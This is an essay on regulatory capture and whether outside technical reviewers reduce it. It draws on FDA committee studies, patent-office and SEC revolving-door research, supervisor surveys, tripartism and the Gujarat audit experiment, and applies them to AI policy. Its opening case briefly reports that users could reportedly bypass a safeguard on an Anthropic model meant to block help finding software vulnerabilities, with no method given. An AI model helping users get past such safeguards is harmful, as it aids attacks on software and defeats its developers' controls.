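# Whether outside technical reviewers reduce the capture of expert advisers to governments and AI developers

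## Insider experts, outside reviewers and the meaning of capture

Governments must decide many questions that their own officials cannot judge without help, such as what a new railway will cost or how dangerous a new AI model is. They turn to specialists, and those who know most about a question usually earn their living in the field it concerns. Capture occurs when the judgement of a regulator or adviser steadily shifts towards the interests of those it is meant to judge, with or without bribery. One proposed remedy is outside technical review, in which a competent person or body from outside the group of practitioners checks the group's advice or claims. Scholars of regulation have long disputed whether this improves the advice or merely adds a second group that can be captured, and the same dispute is now active in the oversight of AI companies.

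A case from June 2026 shows what an official in this position faces. On June 12 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the AI developer Anthropic to suspend exports of two new models, Mythos and Fable, to all foreign destinations and all foreign nationals. Officials believed that users could bypass a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from helping them find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the bypass had turned up only "minor" flaws, which other public models could also find, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press accounts that the warning had also come from industry, through a US company that took the concern to senior officials.

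Lutnick therefore had conflicting technical claims from two firms, one raising an alarm and the other denying it. The government had some testers of its own. A person close to Anthropic told reporters that officials had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it, but their approval did not settle the matter. Homeland Security Newswire's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) reports that company engineers met officials almost daily and that the department lifted the controls on June 30, after two weeks of negotiation. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had captured Lutnick, but most of the people who could tell him how serious the flaw was had some stake in the answer.

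### Capture by an industry

The modern theory of capture goes back to George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". This contradicted the usual view that governments regulate to protect the public. An industry that brings a political party enough votes and money can use the state's power to coerce people for its own ends. It may want subsidies, fixed prices or obstacles for a competing product, but above all it will want to keep out new rivals. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the US airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

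Stigler also tried to measure the effect. In the early 1930s every US state limited the weight of trucks, which were then taking short-haul freight from the railways. The limits were looser in states where farms had many trucks, where the roads were good, and where railway hauls were long, so trucks competed less with trains. These three variables explained about half of the variation between states in weight limits for four-wheel trucks. The pattern is consistent with railway and farm influence, but the link with road quality could equally reflect legislators' wish to protect weak roads from heavy trucks.

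Stigler thought it useless to preach to commissioners about their duty. He argued that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward its members for something other than serving the industry. The same advice would apply to a reviewer. Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, and a fiftieth-anniversary assessment in ProMarket treats the article's most famous sentence as an overclaim.

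Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a much stricter standard because they thought observers saw capture wherever an industry had benefited from a rule. They define capture as a consistent or repeated shift in regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's, brought about by the industry's own intent and action. Under their standard, anyone who alleges capture should define the public interest specifically enough to be proved wrong, and show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry. The accuser must also show that the industry acted deliberately, not just that it had a motive, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

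Some famous cases fail this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the US broadcast band, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted fewer competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker re-examined the record and found essentially no evidence for that story, according to Moss and Carpenter in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*. Listeners and manufacturers had also supported the refusal. The airline board comes closest to passing, but Carpenter and Moss consider the proof of the airlines' role incomplete.

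Much current use of the word "capture" would also fail this test. In September 2026 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned two AI developers in a post that if they made their preferred rules a condition of slowing down, it would be "just another bid for regulatory capture". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quoted the post with approval. In the post, Sacks alleged a motive, and ties between one of the companies and an organisation that evaluates AI models, but he did not identify a policy that had changed.

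Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter write B for the benefits of a regulation, K for its costs, C for the loss that capture causes, and η for the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation. Capture is weak if B − K − C is at least η and strong if it is less, in which case the public would do better to scrap or replace the regulation. They suspect that some weak capture exists nearly everywhere and that strong capture is rare. In this framework, outside review is worthwhile only if it lowers C by more than it adds to K.

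Regulators can favour industry without being captured. Nolan McCarty, whose theoretical chapter Moss and Carpenter summarise, argued that in very complex fields even a regulator who wants only to serve the public may end up favouring industry, because the regulator depends on industry for information. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites a similar shortage of expertise in agencies that face new technologies, and concludes that legislatures should mostly leave those technologies to general law. An observer who sees only a decision that favours industry cannot tell whether the regulator was captured or lacked expertise. The distinction matters for the remedy, since anyone who knows the field can help a regulator that lacks expertise, but a captured regulator needs someone with no obligations to the field.

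### Capture by a profession

Stigler saw that occupations, like industries, can use regulation to keep out rivals, since practising without a required licence is a crime. He expected US states to have licensed an occupation earlier where its members were numerous and lived in large cities, and tested this on eleven occupations from barbers to lawyers. The results were weak, with more than half of the estimated effects statistically insignificant. Vets, however, differ from the others in having a well-defined set of customers, livestock farmers. States with a lot of livestock for their rural population licensed vets later, which may have been because these customers were organised and resisted licensing.

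Income explains why a profession would want to keep outsiders out, but not why officials accept its word on who is competent. On that question, the sociologist Andrew Abbott's 1988 book, *The System of Professions*, is more useful. It describes professions as competitors for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to diagnose and treat a class of problems. A profession claims jurisdiction before the public, the law and other professions, based on specialised knowledge that lets it "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it", a passage quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, an article on surgical care for older people. Abbott calls these three steps diagnosis, inference and treatment, according to *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?*

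Jurisdictions can pass from one profession to another. A review of Abbott's book, also titled *The system of professions*, mentions psychotherapists taking jurisdiction from the clergy, and lawyers and accountants reaching a settlement. *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* examines the claims to knowledge that doctors and nurses made in their fight over the authority to prescribe drugs. While a profession holds a jurisdiction, though, it has a great deal of power over how others see its work. The sociologist Eliot Freidson argued that medicine became dominant by controlling the terms of its own work and resisting outside interference. According to *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, Freidson held that institutions maintain this autonomy and that technical skill alone would not.

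Professional capture occurs when the recognised practitioners of a field decide what counts as competent advice, and protect their own practices in doing so. It makes outside criticism look incompetent almost by definition, because the people with the right to diagnose also have the right to say what a correct diagnosis is. For example, a statistician might tell a health minister that an operation does no good. The surgeons answer that the statistician has misunderstood which patients need it, and the minister, who cannot judge, asks other surgeons. The surgeons will sometimes be right, but they give the same reply to an ignorant critic as to one who has found a real error, so the minister cannot use the reply to tell which kind of critic the statistician is.

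All of this can happen without anyone intending it. Carpenter and Moss require intent even for what James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's way of seeing things. That standard seems right for accusing a company of wrongdoing, but it is too strict for a profession, since surgeons can sincerely defend an operation that also earns them fees. A claim of professional capture must still meet the other two requirements, which are an independent idea of what good advice would have been and evidence that the actual advice departed from it in the profession's favour.

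### Kinds of outsider and kinds of result

An insider expert belongs to the recognised group of practitioners whose work or interests are under review. "Outsider" is a looser term that covers people with very different strengths.

Some outside reviewers, such as a university economist who checks a bank regulator's model, share the insiders' discipline and differ only in their ties. Kwak recommends academic advisory boards partly because they might make agencies consider a wider range of research. An academic reviewer can follow every step of the argument, but may have learned the same mistakes as the insiders at the same universities. Their ties may also differ less than they appear to. Luigi Zingales, in another chapter of Carpenter and Moss's volume, asks whether special interests have captured academic economists. If they have, an agency with honest staff could still get slanted advice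 from the profession it relies on.

Other outsiders come from an adjacent discipline. The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs uses cost-benefit analysis to review regulations from many agencies. An analyst there with no training in toxicology can notice that an agency counted the same saved lives twice in a rule on chemicals, but would probably miss a badly chosen dose in the underlying experiment.

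Lay members, such as consumer representatives, can point out who bears the consequences. Daniel Schwarcz studied programmes that give consumers a voice in regulation and concluded that they work under particular conditions, including a common purpose and organisations with both expertise and legitimacy. A lay member without technical competence can ask why nobody has considered tenants or patients but cannot check the calculation, and is therefore an outsider but not fully an outside reviewer.

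The claim that outside review "works" can also refer to four different results. If an independent security team had tested the Fable bypass in June and shown that it exposed far more than minor flaws, the team would have found an error. Anthropic's engineers might then have revised what they were telling the department, which would be a change in advice. Lutnick might have kept the controls in place longer because of the new advice, which would be a change in the decision. At the next release, the engineers might have given a franker estimate before anyone checked, a sign that the insiders had become less biased.

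Each of these can happen without the next. Officials ignore sound reviews, and they also change their minds for unrelated reasons. The real controls ended after a negotiation, and their lifting alone is not enough to tell which argument, if any, prevailed. A drop in bias is the hardest of the four to establish. Insiders who expect a check may report more carefully without changing their views, and go back to their old habits when the checking stops. To detect a real change, a researcher would have to look at work that the insiders did not expect anyone to examine. The evidence from public works, government advice and AI companies therefore has to be sorted by which of the four results it concerns, because a finding about one does not establish another.

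### Two opposed expectations

Supporters of outside review expect it to bring independence. In an argument quoted by Moss and Carpenter, the game theorists Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort say that when several regulators share the oversight of an industry, each holds only part of the information and has less discretion to misuse it, which makes collusion harder to arrange. Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz add that a general body such as the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs is harder to capture than one that handles a single issue. Even reviewers who are often wrong may help, because an insider who must answer a poor objection still has to state reasons that others can inspect. Kwak proposes that agencies appoint their own devil's advocates to put the contrary view.

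Sceptics doubt that outsiders know enough, or that they stay independent for long. Moss and Carpenter observe that if the real shortage is of expertise, dividing oversight may make things worse, because each body has less capacity and relies more on industry insiders. The worry that overseers will be captured over time goes back to at least 1892, when the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railways, because with age it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Carpenter and Moss note that scholars have quoted Olney's letter ever since as proof of capture, although it records only an interested party's prediction. An opinion column, Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), similarly predicts that the experts advising a future federal AI agency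 would come from non-profits funded by the same donors who invested in a leading developer.

These expectations can be tested against each other. If independence matters more than knowledge, reviewers without ties should find errors that the insiders missed, even if they know the field less well. If knowledge matters more, they will miss those errors too, or report errors that don't exist. And if Olney was right, a review that works in its first year should be less effective ten years later.

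## How expert advisers are captured, and how outsiders follow

Olney expected the railway commission to change its outlook with age, but he did not say in his letter how that would happen. Later researchers have studied four ways an industry can influence the people who judge it: paying them, offering them future jobs, controlling what they know, and making them feel that they belong. None of these requires the adviser to have started as an insider, so they apply equally to outside reviewers.

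### Money

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) convenes committees of experts, mostly academic doctors and scientists, to vote on questions such as whether to approve a new drug. Some of these experts have financial ties to drug companies. A study that the FDA commissioned in 2009 and an earlier, smaller one both found no statistically significant relationship between those ties and the votes.

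In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 committee members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company sponsoring the drug had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03). For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were 4.97 times as high (p = 0.005). The Incidental Economist's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014) gives these results as probabilities of voting for the sponsor, which were 52% for committee members overall, 63% for members with an exclusive tie, and 84% for members of the sponsor's advisory boards.

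FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like members with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). Those who had taken honoraria from both sides were somewhat less favourable to the sponsor, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014). So the bias seems to come from dependence on one company rather than contact with the industry in general. A doctor who consults for five drug companies loses little by offending one of them, whereas a reviewer whose fees all come from the company under review could lose all of that income.

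Another possible explanation is that companies recruit advisory board members who already think well of their products. Comparing members with and without ties cannot rule this out. The cause may not matter much to an official choosing a panel, since the member with the exclusive tie is more likely to back the sponsor either way. It matters more when choosing a remedy, because a ban on payments would not change the mind of someone who already favored the product.

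Bias in a member's vote also need not change the committee's advice. At the median meeting, about 13% of participants had a reported conflict, or two people on a panel of fifteen. If each is 11 percentage points more likely to vote for the sponsor, the expected tally moves by about a fifth of a vote. This is consistent with later research, reported by Gaffney (2015) in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, which concluded that conflicts of interest had little practical effect on the outcome of committee votes.

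People are poor judges of how much gifts influence them. In one survey that The Incidental Economist describes, only 5% of radiation oncologists thought that gifts might affect them, but a third thought that gifts would affect other radiation oncologists. Another study followed doctors who attended expenses-paid symposia on new drugs. Of the doctors interviewed, 85% said that such an invitation would not influence them, but their prescriptions of those drugs then nearly tripled. An adviser's sincere claim to be independent is therefore weak evidence that they are.

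### Careers

Staff often move between a regulatory agency and the companies or law firms it deals with, a pattern known as the revolving door. The usual fear is that officials go easy on a firm because they hope to work there. Economists have also proposed that the revolving door can make officials stricter. If firms hire former officials for their skill, ambitious officials have a reason to show that skill by learning the rules thoroughly and enforcing them hard where future employers can see it.

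The best evidence for the fear of capture comes from the US patent office. Its examiners decide whether to grant a patent, and many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that write the applications. Every letter between the two sides names both the examiner and the firm, so a firm can easily learn which examiners have treated it well. The office assigns applications within each specialist unit more or less at random, which makes it hard for an examiner to pick out the good ones from a favoured firm.

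Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million applications to the examiners who decided them and to the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to their future employers than to other firms. An examiner might simply have liked a firm's work and joined it for that reason, so the two economists looked for signs that job prospects were the cause. They found several:

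- Examiners also granted more patents (6.2–11%) to firms in the same ZIP code as the one that eventually hired them. These were firms where they might plausibly have applied.
- The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old university, an area where they were likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the agency were not.

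The patents that examiners granted to their future employers were also worse, receiving 21–27% fewer citations on average, which suggests that the examiners had applied a lower standard. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that none of these findings implies an explicit bargain, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same results.

The picture is nearly the opposite at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them later joined private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief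 executive personally.

SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the agency had been tougher while they worked for it. deHaan and colleagues scored firms by how many such cases they had defended. A move from the middle of that scale to the 75th percentile was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4% higher likelihood of a charge against the chief executive. The researchers did not find the same toughness among lawyers who left for other kinds of law firm, which is some evidence against the explanation that abler lawyers win more and also get better offers. On some measures, however, lawyers bound for the specialist firms were softer if they worked in Washington, close to the agency's leadership, or if they later joined a firm that already employed many former SEC staff.

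The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a favour by dropping an investigation. Project On Government Oversight's *Dangerous Liaisons* (2013) made this criticism, saying that the research covered only "a sliver of the SEC's work" and omitted rule-writing and the exemptions the agency grants to particular companies. deHaan and colleagues concede much of this. They tried to test for the problem indirectly by examining cases with heavy media coverage, where the agency would have found it hard not to file charges, and saw no difference in how hard the lawyers pushed.

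The two studies can be reconciled by considering whether the future employer gains from a favour or from a display of skill. A patent examiner's leniency directly benefits the law firm that may later offer the examiner a job. An SEC lawyer's toughness hurts a company that has done wrong, while the defence firm that may later hire the lawyer earns its fees regardless and sees the lawyer's skill at first hand. This suggests that the AI reviewers to worry about are those who hope to join the company under review because, like the patent examiner, they could benefit a future employer by being lenient.

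Research on banking reached a similar conclusion to the SEC study. The World Economic Forum's *Banking regulation and the revolving door* (2014) describes work by Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who compared the flow of workers between US bank regulators and private employers with the intensity of regulation. According to PBS, they interpret the results as "regulatory schooling": when enforcement is heavy, banks want people who understand the rules, so regulators gain from rules complex enough to make that knowledge valuable. This is still a distortion, though not one that makes regulators lenient with banks.

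Officials seem to value being able to leave for outside jobs. US law restricts the later employment of federal staff whose base salary exceeds a threshold. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, used federal payroll data and found an unusual number of employees just below that threshold, which suggests that some may have passed up a raise to avoid the restrictions. However, the restrictions' practical effect looks modest. According to Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door*, the researchers estimate that abolishing all such restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3% and cut companies' compliance costs by about $340 million a year.

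Regulators also hire people from the private sector, and the evidence on the effects is mixed. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest, although that sample was small. Colonnello, Koetter and colleagues (2026), in *The Reverse Revolving Door in the Supervision of European Banks*, report that 40% of the executives on the boards of national bank supervisors had worked in finance, and that their appointment generally made no difference to banks' capital, growth or market value. However, banks briefly rose in value when their own former staff joined the board that supervised them. McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* describes favouritism towards a former employer that fades over time. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of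 the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues against a single rule for all agencies and roles.

### Information

An industry can also shape a decision without offering anyone anything. Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, called this "information capture" in a 2010 *Duke Law Journal* article on how US agencies make rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on AI rules, cites her article. An agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, and a court may later strike the rule down if the agency ignored a significant objection. Anyone who might want to sue therefore has a reason to raise every conceivable point in as much detail as possible, and the law doesn't penalize them for submitting too much.

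The agency's staff have to work through a mass of technical material written by companies. Groups with small budgets cannot keep up and drop out, which leaves the agency arguing mainly with those companies. Even if the material is accurate and the staff are honest and have no wish to work in the industry, they end up deciding on the industry's terms because nobody else is left to propose others.

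Wagner and two colleagues later examined about ninety US Environmental Protection Agency rules on toxic air pollution. Industry sent more than three-quarters of the comments, while public-interest groups took part in only about half of the rules. The imbalance in AI policy is similar. An interviewee in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior European Commission members registered in 2023 were with industry.

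These figures measure who took part, but not how their participation affected the rules. Measuring that effect would require knowing what rule the agency would have written if it had received balanced information. Information has the most convincing mechanism of the four channels, but its effect is the least well measured.

Technical skill only partly protects reviewers from capture. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed compared arguing with AI companies over engineering details to arguing with the military about its own statistics: the military knows far more of them and can always produce more. A skilled outsider can follow the argument but still depends on the company for the numbers. Withholding information has much the same effect as overwhelming reviewers with it. Interviewees complained, for example, that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

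### Identity

James Kwak describes three routes to cultural capture, in which regulators absorb an industry's outlook. Regulators are more likely to adopt a position if it comes from someone they see as part of their own group, someone of higher status, or someone in their social network. He expected the effect to be strongest in industries that are complex, prestigious and socially close to their regulators, and acknowledged it would be hard to detect.

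Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, tried to detect capture with an anonymous survey of 254 supervisors at the two Dutch authorities that oversee banks and financial markets. They asked how much the supervisors agreed with statements about the financial sector, for example that criticism of it "feels like a personal insult" or that they usually say "we" when they talk about it. They also asked how strongly the supervisors identified with their own profession, how long they had previously worked in finance, and how well they did their jobs.

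Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more (a standardised coefficient of 0.18), and those who identified with it more rated their own performance lower (−0.17). This second link was weaker among people with a strong identity as supervisors. Among those whose supervisor identity was one standard deviation below average, the coefficients imply that each further standard deviation of identification with finance went with a drop of about 0.37 standard deviations in self-rated performance. Among those one standard deviation above average, the drop was about 0.03.

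This is the best direct measurement of cultural capture among the studies here, but it is fragile. The simple correlation between supervisors' identification with finance and their performance is only −0.05. The negative link emerges when the regression controls for professional identity, because people who identify strongly with one group tend to identify with others too. The survey was anonymous, so Veltrop and de Haan could not get ratings from managers and asked supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them. Those guesses correlated at just 0.17 with the formal evaluations that supervisors reported.

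A more basic problem is that Veltrop and de Haan conclude that supervisors from the industry are more lenient to banks without having measured leniency. Their survey's questions about performance covered whether people completed their duties. The survey does support the narrower but useful idea that people with a firm professional identity of their own can feel close to an industry without doing their jobs worse. Veltrop and de Haan suggest training and professional associations for supervisors, which they consider more realistic than trying to keep supervisors away from bankers.

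### What experts see in AI policy

Wei and colleagues asked which of these channels affect AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with policy experts from government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone who then worked for a company developing general-purpose AI models. Each interviewee saw a list of possible mechanisms and said which mattered most at the time.

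| Mechanism | How it works | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies frame the problem and set default standards | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby and meet officials directly | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund or promote researchers, who influence policy | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or selectively release information | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to prestigious executives and engineers | 7 |
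| Media capture | Companies influence journalists and coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give money or favours to politicians | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies swamp officials with material | 1 |

Information in the broad sense ranks highest, but overload, Wagner's particular version of it, is mentioned only once. Timing may explain this, since overload works on detailed rulemaking and there was little of that in early 2024. The interviewees disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a major issue, and others expected it to become one as soon as there were rules to interpret.

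The counts show how many experts considered a mechanism important, not how much it changes policy. Lobbying is also easier to notice than a shared outlook, particularly for people who share that outlook. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it was. Most worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern.

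Interviewees described ties between companies and people who are supposed to be independent of them. University researchers often need a company's computing power to study large models, which pushes them towards work that the company finds useful. One interviewee recalled asking a group of people at an AI ethics conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind laboratory. A large percentage had. Another pointed out that AI auditors attend and speak at the same events as the companies they may have to judge.

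### Outsiders who stay

Two US regulators have treated prolonged closeness between examiners or inspectors and the companies they oversee as a risk in itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, used to station teams of examiners permanently inside the largest ones. In 2013 an international team of supervisors reviewed the agency's work at its request and warned that resident examiners could lose their objectivity. In 2014 the agency decided to move many of them from the banks to its own offices. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at power plants, but it has long limited each inspector to seven years at the same plant.

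The two agencies feared how daily contact with people at the bank or the plant would affect their examiners and inspectors. These staff worked for the government, earned no fees from the firms they inspected, and in many cases had never worked in the industry. Barth, Caprio and Levine, whom Veltrop and de Haan quote, compare the regulator's position to refereeing in front of a home crowd, because the financiers who jeer at a regulator's decisions are people the regulator meets every day.

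Whether closeness grows with time is less certain. Stefano Pagliari discussed staff rotation as one remedy in the International Centre for Financial Regulation's *Making Good Financial Regulation* (2012). Veltrop and de Haan reject it because, they say, the length of time a person had spent as a supervisor did not affect identification with finance. Their own regression results do not support this. Years as a supervisor are associated with identification almost as strongly as years spent working in finance, with a statistically significant coefficient of 0.14 compared with 0.18.

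A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the years caused the attachment, since supervisors who like the financial sector may also be the ones who stay. Still, the result gives some support to sceptics of outside review, and it makes the nuclear regulator's compromise seem reasonable. An inspector who has spent several years at a plant knows which pumps tend to fail and which managers tend to play down a fault, and a newcomer has to learn this from scratch. A seven-year limit keeps most of that knowledge but still ends the relationship. Evaluators who work inside AI companies face the same trade-off, though so far over much shorter periods.

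### A third party at the table

Ian Ayres, an American economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, developed this trade-off into a general argument in a 1991 article and in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They started from the benefits of cooperation. A company and an inspector who expect to meet many times can trust each other, because if either one cheats, the other can retaliate at the next visit. The company fixes a fault promptly, the inspector refrains from prosecuting, and both avoid an expensive fight.

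The conditions that help an inspector and a company cooperate honestly also help capture grow. When the two sides meet regularly and can return favours, the inspector may overlook violations and the company may make the inspector's life pleasant in return. Rotating inspectors or taking away their discretion makes capture harder, but it also makes honest cooperation harder.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting regulators stay close to the companies they regulate, but adding a public-interest group to guard against capture, an arrangement they called tripartism. The group, such as a trade union in workplace safety, would receive all the information that the regulator has, join the negotiations, and have the same power as the regulator to take the company to court. A company that wanted to escape the rules would then have to win over both the regulator and the group.

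Suppose that escaping a rule is worth *b* to the company, capturing the agency costs *a*, and capturing the guardian costs *g*. Capture is profitable without a guardian if *b* > *a*, and with one only if *b* > *a* + *g*. The guardian therefore prevents capture only when *b* lies between *a* and *a* + *g*. If escaping a rule is worth $10 million and capturing the agency costs $6 million, a guardian who would cost $5 million to capture prevents the agency's capture, but one who would cost $1 million does not.

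Ayres and Braithwaite also concluded that some capture is desirable. A law may require a factory to install costly equipment that makes nobody safer, and an inspector who lets the factory off has broken the rule but done no harm. They called this efficient capture, and hoped that a sensible guardian would allow it while opposing the harmful kind. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture at all, since the policy has not moved away from the public interest. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it also has a practical side, because a reviewer who treats every concession to industry as a sign of corruption will block some good ones.

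Ayres and Braithwaite foresaw the objection that interest groups will try to influence the guardian as well. They proposed that several groups compete for the guardian's seat, so that a group that had become lenient would lose it to a stricter one. This requires at least some of the competing groups to be independent of the industry.

The FDA's drug committees allow a partial test of whether outsiders are captured too, because they include a consumer representative and usually a patient representative alongside the scientists. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. They searched for advocacy organisations in which the representatives were active, then for those organisations' donors in the same year. At 38% of the meetings, at least one of the two representatives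 was active in an organisation that took money from drug companies. At 10.7%, the organisation took money from the company whose drug was under review. On the committee for nervous system drugs, consumer representatives with ties to drug-company money attended 88.9% of its meetings.

Kanter and Mankowitz counted an organisation as free of drug money if they could not identify its donors, so the true shares are probably higher. At the meetings, the representatives often did not disclose their ties to sponsor-funded organisations. The FDA's conflict-of-interest form does little to prompt such disclosure, because its instructions do not explicitly mention links to organisations and mostly concern the kinds of ties scientists have.

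Industry can also influence the outside speakers who address a committee. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* describes a hearing on a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug at which many speakers urged approval. Many of them had received money from Sprout, for example for travel, or represented organisations in a coalition campaigning on the issue.

These findings cast some doubt on the idea that competition will keep guardians honest. Kanter and Mankowitz cite earlier surveys which found that 68% of patient advocacy organisations, and 83% of the largest ones, took money from drug, device or biotechnology companies. If most of the groups competing to be the guardian have the same donors, replacing one with another may change little. Influencing a guardian could also be cheap, since a donation that keeps a patient group running is a minor expense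 for a company with a major drug to sell.

This test has limits. Kanter and Mankowitz did not measure whether the ties changed any votes. Pham-Kanter's earlier results suggest that money from several competing companies may not bias an adviser towards any one of them. If so, the 10.7% is a better indication of the risk of bias than the 38%. The FDA's representatives are also much weaker than the guardian Ayres and Braithwaite had in mind, because each has a voice and usually a vote on a panel of scientists but cannot take anyone to court.

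Despite the industry's many ties to the advisory committees, they were, if anything, stricter than the FDA. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the FDA followed its advisers in most cases, and that when the two disagreed, the agency was more likely to favour approval. The committees' weakness was that the FDA could choose when to consult them, and the number of votes it asked for fell over those years. In July 2025 advisers voted 10–1 that two companies had not sufficiently shown that their drug worked for post-traumatic stress disorder, and the agency rejected the application in September. It then went months without convening another drug committee, according to BioSpace's *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*.

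## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

The FDA can choose not to consult its advisers, but many companies have much more power over their reviewers because they choose them, pay them and decide whether to hire them again. This client-pays arrangement is the norm in financial accounting and common in credit ratings, food safety and environmental certification. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. They worked with a regulator in India to create a market without direct hiring for two years, and measured how honestly the auditors reported.

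### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Private firms audit the plants in the experiment. The auditor visits each plant in three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

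The plants hired and paid their auditors, but the rules already included several safeguards. Each audit team needed four people with degrees in relevant sciences and engineering, and had to renew its certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

Before the experiment, the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but an honest audit of a textile factory would have cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken. The Board's staff reviewed the reports only cursorily, and industry sued unsuccessfully to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board never followed them up.

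The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Duflo and colleagues picked about half of the plants at random and changed the terms for their auditors in 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, and nothing from the plant.
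- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges visit a sample of these plants, without telling the auditors that this might happen.

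Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, the auditors reported about 85% of readings within the limits but the colleges found 56%, a false compliance rate of 29 percentage points.

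The new terms cut that gap by about 80%. Plants knew when an auditor was coming and may have run more cleanly that day, so the auditors may not have made up the whole 29 points. But plants under the new terms had the same advance notice, so this cannot explain why their auditors' reports were so much more accurate. Some false reporting remained under the new terms, with 39% of the auditors' particle readings still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

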